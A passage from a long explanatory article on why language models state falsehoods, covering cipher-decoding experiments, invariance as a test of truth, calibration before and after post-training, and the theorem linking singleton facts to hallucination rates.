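where ε is a small margin. As n grows, the probability that a random sequence falls in this set approaches one for any fixed margin. The most probable sequence stays outside it if the margin is small enough.

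Text behaves in a similar way, although its tokens depend on one another. People's writing mixes predictable words with surprising ones. A program that takes the most probable token at every step produces text that readers could mostly have guessed. It also tends to loop, because each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable. This is called the likelihood trap. Beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable, has the same problem with stories and conversation. It works well for translation and speech recognition, where the input largely determines the output.

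Sampling avoids the trap because it mostly produces typical text, but typical text needn't be true. When a model has no information about someone's birthday, its typical answers are ordinary dates, and nearly all of them are wrong.

### When the right answer is an improbable string

Some tasks have one correct output, even if it looks odd. The rot-13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and decoding moves each letter back. The procedure is the same whether the message is a sentence or nonsense. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used tasks like this to test whether a model's accuracy depends on the probability of the correct answer.

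Researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of these versions to make a third, very improbable set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly and 13% of the improbable ones. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it succeeded 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of single-token words, so a failure to represent letters doesn't explain the gap.

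The researchers explain the result with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well an output accounts for the coded message, and the second is the output's probability as text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every output except the right one, and the second wouldn't matter. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several outputs remain possible. Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for the correct but odd sentence and 0.05 for a wrong but familiar one, and the familiar one is a thousand times as probable as text. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 50, so the wrong sentence gets about 98% of the probability that the two share. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model carries out this calculation internally, but one of GPT-4's errors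 fits the pattern. The correct decoding was "Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", and the model wrote "Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

A year later the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with rewards to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is about as wide. The model also used more tokens of reasoning when the answer was improbable. It did about as well on a rare cipher, a shift of 12, as on the common shift of 13 when the answers were probable, but worse on the rare one when they were less probable.

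The 2025 paper *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* found traces of the same effect in two reasoning models. QwQ-32B failed when the hidden message consisted of nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded its message correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly included the objection that the output "does not make sense in English". All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could use Python code for such a task, which would shift the letters correctly whether or not the result was English.

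### Invariance as a mark of truth

Lopez-Paz concludes that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, because rare events do happen and lies can be repeated often. He proposes a different test, taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick, which is that an objective fact stays the same under all admissible transformations, meaning changes of viewpoint, source or measuring conditions that shouldn't affect it. In relativity, for example, the length of a rod depends on the observer's motion, but the space-time interval between two events doesn't. Likewise, people trust that Paris is the capital of France because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias all agree. A claim that appears a million times in one source and nowhere else would fail this test.

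The essay includes a statistical example in which the rule with the lowest error is not the stable one. A quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance e²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance e²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y in environments that differ in the number e. X₁ is a cause of Y, and the best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in every environment, with an average squared error of e². Where e is 3, that error is 9. The best rule there that uses both X₁ and X₂ is 0.1 X₁ + 0.9 X₂, and its error is only 0.9, so training on this environment favours it. Where e is 0.1, however, the same rule has an error of 0.81, compared with 0.01 for X₁ alone.

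Lopez-Paz acknowledges only limited evidence that training methods based on this idea beat ordinary training. He sketches a procedure for trained language models. The model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, then answers from each one, and a further prompt extracts whatever the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, the model should abstain. The procedure differs from asking one question many times and taking a majority vote, because the context changes between answers. The essay reports no trial of it.

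It could plausibly catch errors that depend on wording, such as the answer about electric charge that changed with a paraphrase. But it is hard to say which changes of context are admissible. A model answering as the confused quiz contestant should answer "Sydney", so the true answer is not invariant if his perspective is included. Excluding him requires a reason to think he is unreliable about capitals, which is part of what the test was supposed to discover. Lopez-Paz accepts that no list of admissible changes is available in advance. Following Nozick, he expects knowledge of facts and knowledge of the right changes to improve together, as they have in science. This reasonably describes how researchers work over decades, but a program can't use it to choose five prompts.

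Checking for invariance can also miss true answers. If only one local newspaper reported the lottery result, a model might recall it under one prompt and fail under four others. The procedure would then discard the correct answer or abstain.

A falsehood that is stable across sources is a more serious problem. Suppose five contexts each give the true answer with probability 0.7 and the same false answer with probability 0.3, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the contexts' errors are independent, an answer on which all five agree is 98.6% likely to be true. If all five depend on the same misconception, they are right or wrong together, so the answer they agree on is still only 70% likely to be true. Five personas of one model are much closer to the second case, since they share the same parameters and training text. Lopez-Paz likewise says that varying the context can expose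 effects of framing, but not errors shared by the whole corpus.

He recommends checking for those errors with other models, retrieved documents or experiments. Other models have usually trained on much of the same web, and documents copy one another, so a popular misconception about cracking knuckles can survive both checks. Sources that tend to make different errors are more useful, particularly since falsehoods tend to cluster in certain documents. An experiment can correct even a mistake that every source repeats, because its result doesn't depend on what people have written.

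## When a model's probabilities match how often it is right

A model that names Canberra in 60% of its attempts, counting every wording, is in a sense 60% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia. How much that number is worth depends on the model's record with other questions. If its answers are right about 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%, about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and so on, the model is calibrated. In symbols,

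P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

The idea is familiar from weather forecasting. A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with a dry day. It takes many forecasts, grouped by the chance of rain that they gave. This is an invented record of 200 days:

| Forecast chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
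|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The forecaster is calibrated at 10% and 40% but overconfident at 70% and 90%. A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and overconfidence pulls them below it. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps between forecast and frequency, weighting each row by its share of the forecasts:

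ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in row b and N is the total. The forecaster's ECE is (40 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.1) / 200, or 0.03. For a language model, the forecasts are its answers to a set of questions, which are checked against a list of reference answers instead of the weather.

### Why a lower loss favours calibration

Suppose a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on a large group of questions, but the favourite is right on only 60% of them. Now lower the favourite's probability to 60% on every question in the group, and scale up the other answers in proportion, so that together they have 40% instead of 30%. Where the favourite is right, the loss rises by log(0.7 / 0.6), or 0.154 nats. Where another answer is right, it falls by log(0.4 / 0.3), or 0.288 nats. The average change is

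0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023 nats

A model with such a gap between confidence and accuracy could therefore lower its loss by making the same adjustment for every question, without knowing which ones it gets wrong.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, Apple, 2025) bases its explanation of calibration on this argument. The paper proves that a model's confidence in its favourite answers is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such reweighting, based on confidence alone, would lower its loss. Suppose one adds the same small amount to the log probability of every wording of the favourite answer and rescales the probabilities. Just as for a single token, the average loss changes at a rate equal to the predicted frequency minus the observed frequency, here 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The loss curves upwards as a function of the amount added, so it is lowest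 exactly where this rate is zero and the two frequencies agree.

The theorem doesn't show that real models reach this point. To argue that they do, the researchers assume that if a model could readily learn an adjustment that lowers its loss, it will already have learned it during pretraining. They have proved only weaker versions of this claim. Still, it requires much less of training than reaching the global minimum of the loss, which real models don't do.

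The same assumption may explain why some other neural networks, such as image classifiers, are badly overconfident. Their developers care mostly about accuracy and often continue training after the loss on new images has started to rise. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text closely and stop before it rises.

### From answer letters to meanings

Calibration is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer can be a single token, A, B, C or D. Early tests used the probability of each answer's wording instead, and calibration was poor. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on many sets of questions and answered whether they were calibrated with "a relatively emphatic no". When asked which process has oxygen and sugar as its products, T5 gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00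 among the four options and "photosynthesis", the right answer, 0.00.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that larger models were better calibrated. They also introduced a second way to measure confidence, which is to show the model an answer it has proposed, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of the token for "true". OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and that post-training made their calibration worse. Müller, Popovič and colleagues point out in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) that the report did not examine how the distribution of confidence had changed.

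Open questions are harder because different wordings of the same answer have to be counted together. Nakkiran and colleagues asked a model each question 50 times at temperature 1, with five example questions and answers in the prompt. For most of the mathematics questions, a program extracted the final answers and compared them as strings. For the remaining questions, a separate language model reduced each response to its core answer, and on factual questions it also judged which answers agreed. The model's semantic confidence is the share of responses in the largest group of matching answers. If 35 of the 50 responses to a question about the capital of France name Paris in some form, the confidence is 70%. The model is counted as right if the answer in its largest group matches the reference answer.

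They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four collections:

- GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions
- SimpleQA, which has factual questions chosen because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o found them hard

The prompts asked for either a word or phrase or a full sentence. For mathematics only, some prompts asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out its working before the answer. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters. There were more than 650 combinations in all.

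Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four collections when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Post-trained models and chain-of-thought answers were not reliably calibrated. The table gives a smoothed version of the ECE for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Stage and answer style | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
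| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is close to the maximum, and it requires a model to give the same answer nearly every time and almost always be wrong. Formatting may have contributed, since Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length when the prompt asked for a bare answer, and the researchers excluded responses that were too long. The fourth row is therefore weak evidence about post-training in general, but the first two rows are typical of the base models.

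Without chain of thought, the more accurate of these base models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones, unlike in the earlier multiple-choice studies. A small model that can't do competition mathematics gives many different answers to the same problem, so even its most common answer makes up a small share of the total, and this low confidence matches its low accuracy.

### Predicting the answer before writing it

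It is not obvious why training on tokens should calibrate a model's probabilities over meanings. To lower the total probability of complete answers that mean Paris from 70% to 60%, a model has to adjust its probabilities token by token, starting with the first. It has to shift probability among openings such as "Paris", "It's" and "The", and the right shift depends on how likely each opening is to end in Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict calibration only where a model can estimate, from the question alone, how its finished answers will be distributed over meanings. The model can make this estimate without knowing the right answer.

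A model needs to predict its answer before writing it to be calibrated. This is easy for the capital of France. In a long mathematics problem, the model can't do this because the final answer depends on working it hasn't written yet. That dependence is also why chain of thought improves the answers.

The researchers tested this explanation with a LoRA adapter, a small trainable add-on to a model. They trained it to predict the model's final answer directly from the question, without reasoning, and measured how closely its distribution matched the model's actual answers. The training did not use correct answers. They repeated this on GSM8K for five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles. Where the adapter matched the model's answers closely, the model was well calibrated. The cases with a poor match and high calibration error were the chain-of-thought ones and the smallest model answering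 in sentences. Fifteen data points from one model family and one set of problems can't establish the mechanism, but the explanation could easily have failed this test.

With chain of thought, the base models were unexpectedly underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning on a word problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer has a share of only 60%, but if the same pattern recurs across problems, that answer is right nearly every time. Taking the most common answer therefore works well here, despite the poor calibration.

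Müller and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about long reasoning. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Of four confidence measures, only agreement between repeated answers was well calibrated among post-trained models. The percentages the models stated and the probabilities they gave to "true" were mostly close to 100%, whether or not the answer was right.

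The two studies measured different things, however. Müller and colleagues drew 10 responses per prompt instead of 50, and on multiple-choice questions they had the model judge each option separately. They mainly summarized results across models with the correlation between confidence and accuracy, but a model whose accuracy was always 20 points below its confidence would have a perfect correlation and an ECE of 0.2. They also checked reliability diagrams and found them well aligned. Agreement between answers therefore seems to be a useful signal even after post-training, but this is a weaker result than Nakkiran and colleagues' for base models.

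### What post-training does to confidence

The argument from loss applies only to training with cross-entropy, which includes instruction tuning on example responses but not training on preferences or rewards. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and the version with instruction tuning alone were better calibrated than the third, which was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

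Rewards favour overconfidence for a simple reason. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, except that the first is right in 60% of similar cases. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, giving the first answer a probability of p earns on average

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest at p = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.6. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue more generally in *Know When You're Wrong* that reward training keeps adding probability to any output with even a slight advantage, until the model is almost certain of it. They also found that further training with cross-entropy, partly on the model's own correct solutions, can undo the damage, at least on familiar tasks. It reduced the average ECE of a post-trained Qwen3 model with four billion parameters from 0.163 to 0.034 across seven tasks. DPO and a common reward method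 made the model's confidence less reliable on the same data.

Other measurements from 2026 also show that post-trained models are overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base versions and 0.193 for the post-trained versions given the same plain prompt. With the chat format that users normally get, it was 0.220. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format. For Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, accuracy rose from 49% to 58% while the ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

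The format matters partly because models are more confident in answers that the prompt presents as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an identical answer from the user's message to the assistant's, the probability of "true" rose by 16 points on average.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their post-trained versions on 22,267 short factual questions, many about obscure people and things. The ECE was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the base models and between 0.262 and 0.400 for the post-trained versions. Each base model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%, compared with 560 to 2,061 after post-training. When the researchers resampled each of these confident errors ten times, 68% of them came back as the same false name, so asking again would not have exposed most of these mistakes.

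There are two reasons for caution about the exact figures. Huang and colleagues give two different counts of confident errors for the same post-trained Mistral model, 1,366 and 1,630. Their confidence measure is also the geometric mean of the token probabilities in one answer, not an average over meanings. If the first token of a name has a probability of 0.30 and the next three have 0.99 each, the whole string has a probability of 0.29, but the geometric mean is 0.73. The difference between the base and post-trained versions is more informative than either version's number alone, and it has the same direction in all five pairs.

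The effect varies between types of question and between models. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), ordinary training with rewards for correct answers reduced the ECE by about 5% on the type of question used in training and increased it by 9% on others. Müller and colleagues found that the token probabilities of OpenAI's gpt-oss models collapsed onto one option, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which weigh several options in their reasoning, stayed about as well calibrated as a base model's or better. They suspect that differences in training explain this but couldn't test it, because the developers don't disclose enough about how they trained the models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models far smaller than the leading commercial systems, whose base versions are not public. Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately.

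### Calibrated and still wrong

Calibration is always relative to a set of reference answers. Suppose 70% of the texts in a corpus agree on the answer to each of 100 questions. A model that matches the corpus gives each of those answers a probability of 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated against answers drawn from the corpus. But if those answers are all popular misconceptions, the model's most probable answer is wrong on every question.

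The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues is about how well a model's probabilities agree with text like its training text. They don't expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, where the right answers differ from what people tend to write. On trivia and school mathematics, the reference answers are mostly correct, so the low calibration errors show agreement with the facts. These errors also suggest that the training text is mostly right about those subjects.

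Calibrated probabilities can still be almost useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes such forecasts as having no refinement, which means they don't separate wet days from dry ones. The ECE doesn't measure refinement. If post-training pushed a model's confidence to 80% on every question and the model was right on 80% of them, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the errors.

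Birthdays are the extreme case. For people about whom it has no information, a model might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or 0.27%. Over many such people, it would name the right date once in 365 attempts, as often as its confidence implies, so it would be perfectly calibrated despite being wrong 99.7% of the time. Changing the probabilities could not lower its loss without some information about the people. Kalai and his colleagues generalised this case in a theorem that gives a minimum rate of false statements for a calibrated base model.

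## Why error-free training text still leads to false statements

The theorem that sets a minimum rate of false statements for calibrated base models comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. The theorem covers every kind of plausible falsehood, not just wrong birthdays. Georgia Tech, where Vempala teaches, announced in a notice titled *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* that the paper would also appear in *Nature* under that title. The new title refers to the paper's other argument, that tests reward guessing when they count only right answers.

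The researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. Their proof assumes that every statement in the training text is true, and they expect the errors in real text to raise the rate of hallucination further. It isn't obvious that error-free training text should lead to hallucination, because some models never make a false statement. One such model outputs "I don't know" for every prompt, and another copies random passages from its error-free training text. Both have a very high loss on new text, however, so a theorem about false output has to take into account how well a model predicts.

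### Recognising a valid statement

The proof starts with a task that looks easier than writing, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and his colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked uniformly at random. The paper's examples include "There are 2 D's in LADDER", which is valid, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL", which is an error. "I don't know Zdan's birthday" also counts as valid. Flipping a coin for each statement would misclassify half of them on average.

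Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. The text probability of a statement is compared with a threshold of 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Statements above the threshold count as valid, and all others count as errors. For a birthday in a fixed format there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. Nobody has to build this classifier, which serves only to connect a model's false output to a problem that learning theorists have studied for decades.

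The paper's Theorem 1 gives the connection. Let f be the rate at which the model outputs falsehoods, m the rate at which the classifier misclassifies statements, and V the number of valid responses. Then

f ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

where δ measures miscalibration in a way explained below. When prompts differ in their number of possible answers, V is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and E is the smallest number of wrong ones.

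The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. One is accepting a falsehood because the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Falsehoods make up half of the test and are all equally common, so each one makes up 1/(2E) of it. The model's probability of outputting an accepted falsehood is therefore more than twice that falsehood's share of the test. Added together, the model outputs these falsehoods at least twice as often as the classifier wrongly accepts one in the test.

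The classifier can also reject a valid statement because the model gives it a probability of at most 1/E. Valid text makes up half of the test, so the share of valid text in this range is twice the rate of these mistakes. A calibrated model produces text in this range equally often. Valid responses in this range have a total probability of at most V/E, because there are only V valid responses and each one in this range has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest of the model's output in this range is false. Adding the results for both kinds of mistake gives the theorem.

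For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know"), so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5%. A true-or-false question has one wrong answer, so V/E is at least 1 and the formula gives no lower bound.

δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does. An auditor could estimate it by comparing a sample of real text with a sample of the model's output. If δ isn't zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would lower the loss, so pretraining should make δ small. Pretraining calibrates a model's confidence in its most probable answer for the same reason. A small δ is a weaker requirement than that calibration because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that has learned no facts and gives every plausible string the same probability has a δ of zero.

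In an invented example, people asked for a certain person's birthday give the right date 90% of the time and otherwise write "I don't know", but none of their replies are in the training text. The table shows the theorem applied to four models. The second model must have found the date some other way.

| Model's response | Misclassification rate m | δ | Lower bound on f | Actual f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
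| "I don't know" 10%, all 365 dates equally 90% | 45.0% | 0 | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| "I don't know" 10%, the right date 90% | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| "I don't know" 10%, one wrong date 90% | 45.1% | 0.9 | none | 90% |
| "I don't know" 100% | 45.0% | 0.9 | none | 0% |

The bound is nearly exact for the ignorant but calibrated model in the first row. In the last two rows, δ is so large that the theorem allows any rate of false output, and the actual rates are 90% and zero. A model must be miscalibrated to avoid falsehoods about things it doesn't know, but miscalibration alone doesn't make it more truthful.

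The proof does not depend on tokens or transformers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* therefore rejects the common explanation that a model makes false statements because it chooses one word at a time and its earlier words can leave no true way to continue. By the chain rule, any distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of distributions over the next word, and people also produce one word at a time. The paper grants that a particular architecture can cause further errors.

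### Facts that appear only once

How often the classifier fails depends on the subject. The paper's main case is arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Formally, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of equally likely answers, independently of the other questions. In the text, each question is followed by its answer with some fixed probability and otherwise by "I don't know". A training set consists of N such examples.

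If the training set never answers a certain question, the model's probabilities can't depend on the right answer, so we can treat that answer as if it were drawn after training. The classifier is then wrong about half the time on average, whichever answers it accepts. By Theorem 1, the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. It is therefore at least roughly the probability that a new example answers a question that the training set never answered. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

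Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate the chance that a new statement concerns somebody who isn't in the data. The estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of items that occur exactly once divided by the size of the sample. Suppose a sample has ten birthday statements, of which five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and one each is about two people known only from their obituaries. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person. A new statement is much like the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns somebody new.

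Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate. According to a bound the paper takes from earlier work, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the true missing mass with 99% probability when N is 10,000, and within 0.06 points when N is 100 million.

The paper adapts Turing's estimate to allow for abstentions and calls it the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that the training set answers exactly once, divided by N. In the sample above, the singleton rate is 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once, because the denominator counts statements and not people. The theorem for arbitrary facts is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

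f ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. The next table shows the calculation of the bound for birthdays, assuming a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model.

| Training examples N | Allowance for sampling | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
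| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a lower bound of about −0.71, which is uninformative because a rate can't be negative anyway. It doesn't mean that models trained on small samples make fewer false statements. The bound becomes positive at about 330,000 examples and approaches 19.5% as the number of examples grows.

The researchers also construct a calibrated model that comes close to this limit. It memorizes every answer in the training set and abstains on each question as often as the text does. When it answers a question that the training set never answered, it picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, there is a 99% probability that its rate of false output is at most 20.1%. This is close to the lowest rate that can be expected of any calibrated method, and a much higher rate is not statistically necessary.

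This model makes no mistakes about the people who appear once, because it has memorised their birthdays. All its errors concern people who don't appear at all, and the singletons matter only for estimating how many such people to expect. The paper's introduction is easy to misread on this point, since it says that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The 20% is also a share of all responses, including those about Einstein, but responses about people missing from the training text are nearly always false unless the model abstains.

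The model in the construction sometimes outputs "I don't know" in place of a birthday, but only as often as that answer appears in the training text, regardless of whether the model has learned the date. The answer rarely appears there because people who write about a birthday have usually just looked it up or been told it, and people who don't know it seldom write anything. A model that matches this text therefore gives a date as often as informed writers do, but without their information.

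### Lunches, references and films

This analysis grew out of an earlier result about models that write without a prompt. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) give the example of a post saying that someone had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the restaurant had good reviews. A model that predicts such posts well would be useful in a phone keyboard, where it could suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model writes whole posts of this kind, most of them will describe meals that never happened.

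They assume that each document makes at most one claim, that every claim in the training text is true, and that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. They also assume that, after training, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true. Then, with 99% probability,

f ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the monofact rate is the share of them whose claim appears exactly once. The miscalibration term is stricter than δ, which compares the model with the real distribution at only one threshold. It groups claims by the probability the model assigns them and makes the comparison in every group. It uses claims rather than strings because a model can have calibrated token probabilities and still produce gibberish. The 2025 version added prompts and abstentions, which the theory needs to describe a chatbot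 that fails to say "I don't know".

If half of all posts about lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. But few references to academic papers should appear only once in a large corpus, because researchers advertise their papers on CVs and university pages, and several indexes list them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for models to invent references, although models at the time were notorious for it. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

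The same doubt applies to an example in the later paper. In May 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year, and two also named the wrong university. The title probably appears on several web pages, and if it does, missing facts don't explain these errors.

More training text would help with any particular fact, but it might not reduce the share of singletons. In many collections that follow a power law, with a few very common items and many rare ones, the fraction of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their corpora, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

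*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites, reported the first experimental test of the theory. Miao and Kearns took facts from the film database IMDb. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated the facts different numbers of times to control the monofact rate, drew 10,000 statements at random, and trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model then generated 10,000 statements. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

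If the theorem's assumptions held, a calibrated model would have to reach nearly 100% at the upper end. The bigram models must therefore have been badly calibrated there, and Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. A bigram model can also make false statements about films it has seen many times, because it picks the year from the genre alone and so can combine details from two films. The experiment confirms that falsehoods become more common as singletons do, but it can't show that missing facts cause all of them. The researchers report that models with longer contexts hallucinated less but showed the same relationship.

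They also tested the other side of the trade-off by deliberately making models miscalibrated. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made a model more confident about those facts and reduced hallucination by up to 40%, without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. This fits the theory because the repeated examples were all true, so the extra confidence went to true statements. It is also a reason for developers not to remove every duplicate. The article's published version, from February 2026, lists as reviewers "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala. The article is therefore less independent of the theory than it looks, although this is no reason to doubt the measurements.

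### Capitals, spelling and letters

The bound is close to zero for country capitals. There are only about 200 countries, and a web corpus names each capital many times, so almost none of these facts are missing or appear only once. Kalai and his colleagues give Einstein's birthday as a similar example, which large models seldom get wrong. The theorem assumes error-free text, so it doesn't cover the mistakes a model can learn from text that names Sydney as Australia's capital. The paper lists faulty text as a separate cause, "garbage in, garbage out".

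Models also rarely misspell words, for a different reason. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" even if that exact string never occurred in training. The misclassification rate is then low, and so is twice that rate. The same applies to inequalities between numbers, which Kalai and Vempala call systematic facts because rules determine whether they are true. A model may still get them wrong, but the lack of an example does not explain the error.

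Counting letters also follows a simple rule, yet models have made mistakes with it. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, though the right answer is 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek's tokens for the word are D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model doesn't receive the individual letters as input. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably got such questions right by spelling out the word and checking each letter. Since both models presumably had similar training data, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the errors to the weaker model rather than to missing facts.

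Theorem 1 covers this case too. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that a type of model can achieve with any parameters and any threshold. Then m can't be lower than opt, so f is at least 2 × opt less the same two corrections. For multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer out of C, the paper proves a version with no δ:

f ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two. It might have to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". In both cases it predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it gives each completion the same probability in both sentences. With two possible completions, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so the model is wrong at least half the time. No amount of training text would fix this, because the model needs a longer context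 to take "She" or "He" into account.

The paper mentions two further causes of error. Some questions are too hard to compute, such as what an encrypted message says, and more training text would not help a model break a good cipher. Other questions differ from anything in the training text. A model can answer the riddle about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead if the riddle appeared often in its training text, but may get it wrong if it didn't.

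### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* covers only calibrated models, a condition that is easily dropped when people quote the title. Headlines such as *Scientific American*'s "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating" (2024) go much further than the theorem. Kalai and Vempala warn in their introduction against taking the result to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

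False statements are inevitable only in a trivial sense. The softmax gives every string a probability above zero, so any model that samples from the full distribution will eventually output a falsehood. In practice, the rate of falsehoods is what matters, and the theorem puts a lower bound on it only for models that are close to calibrated.
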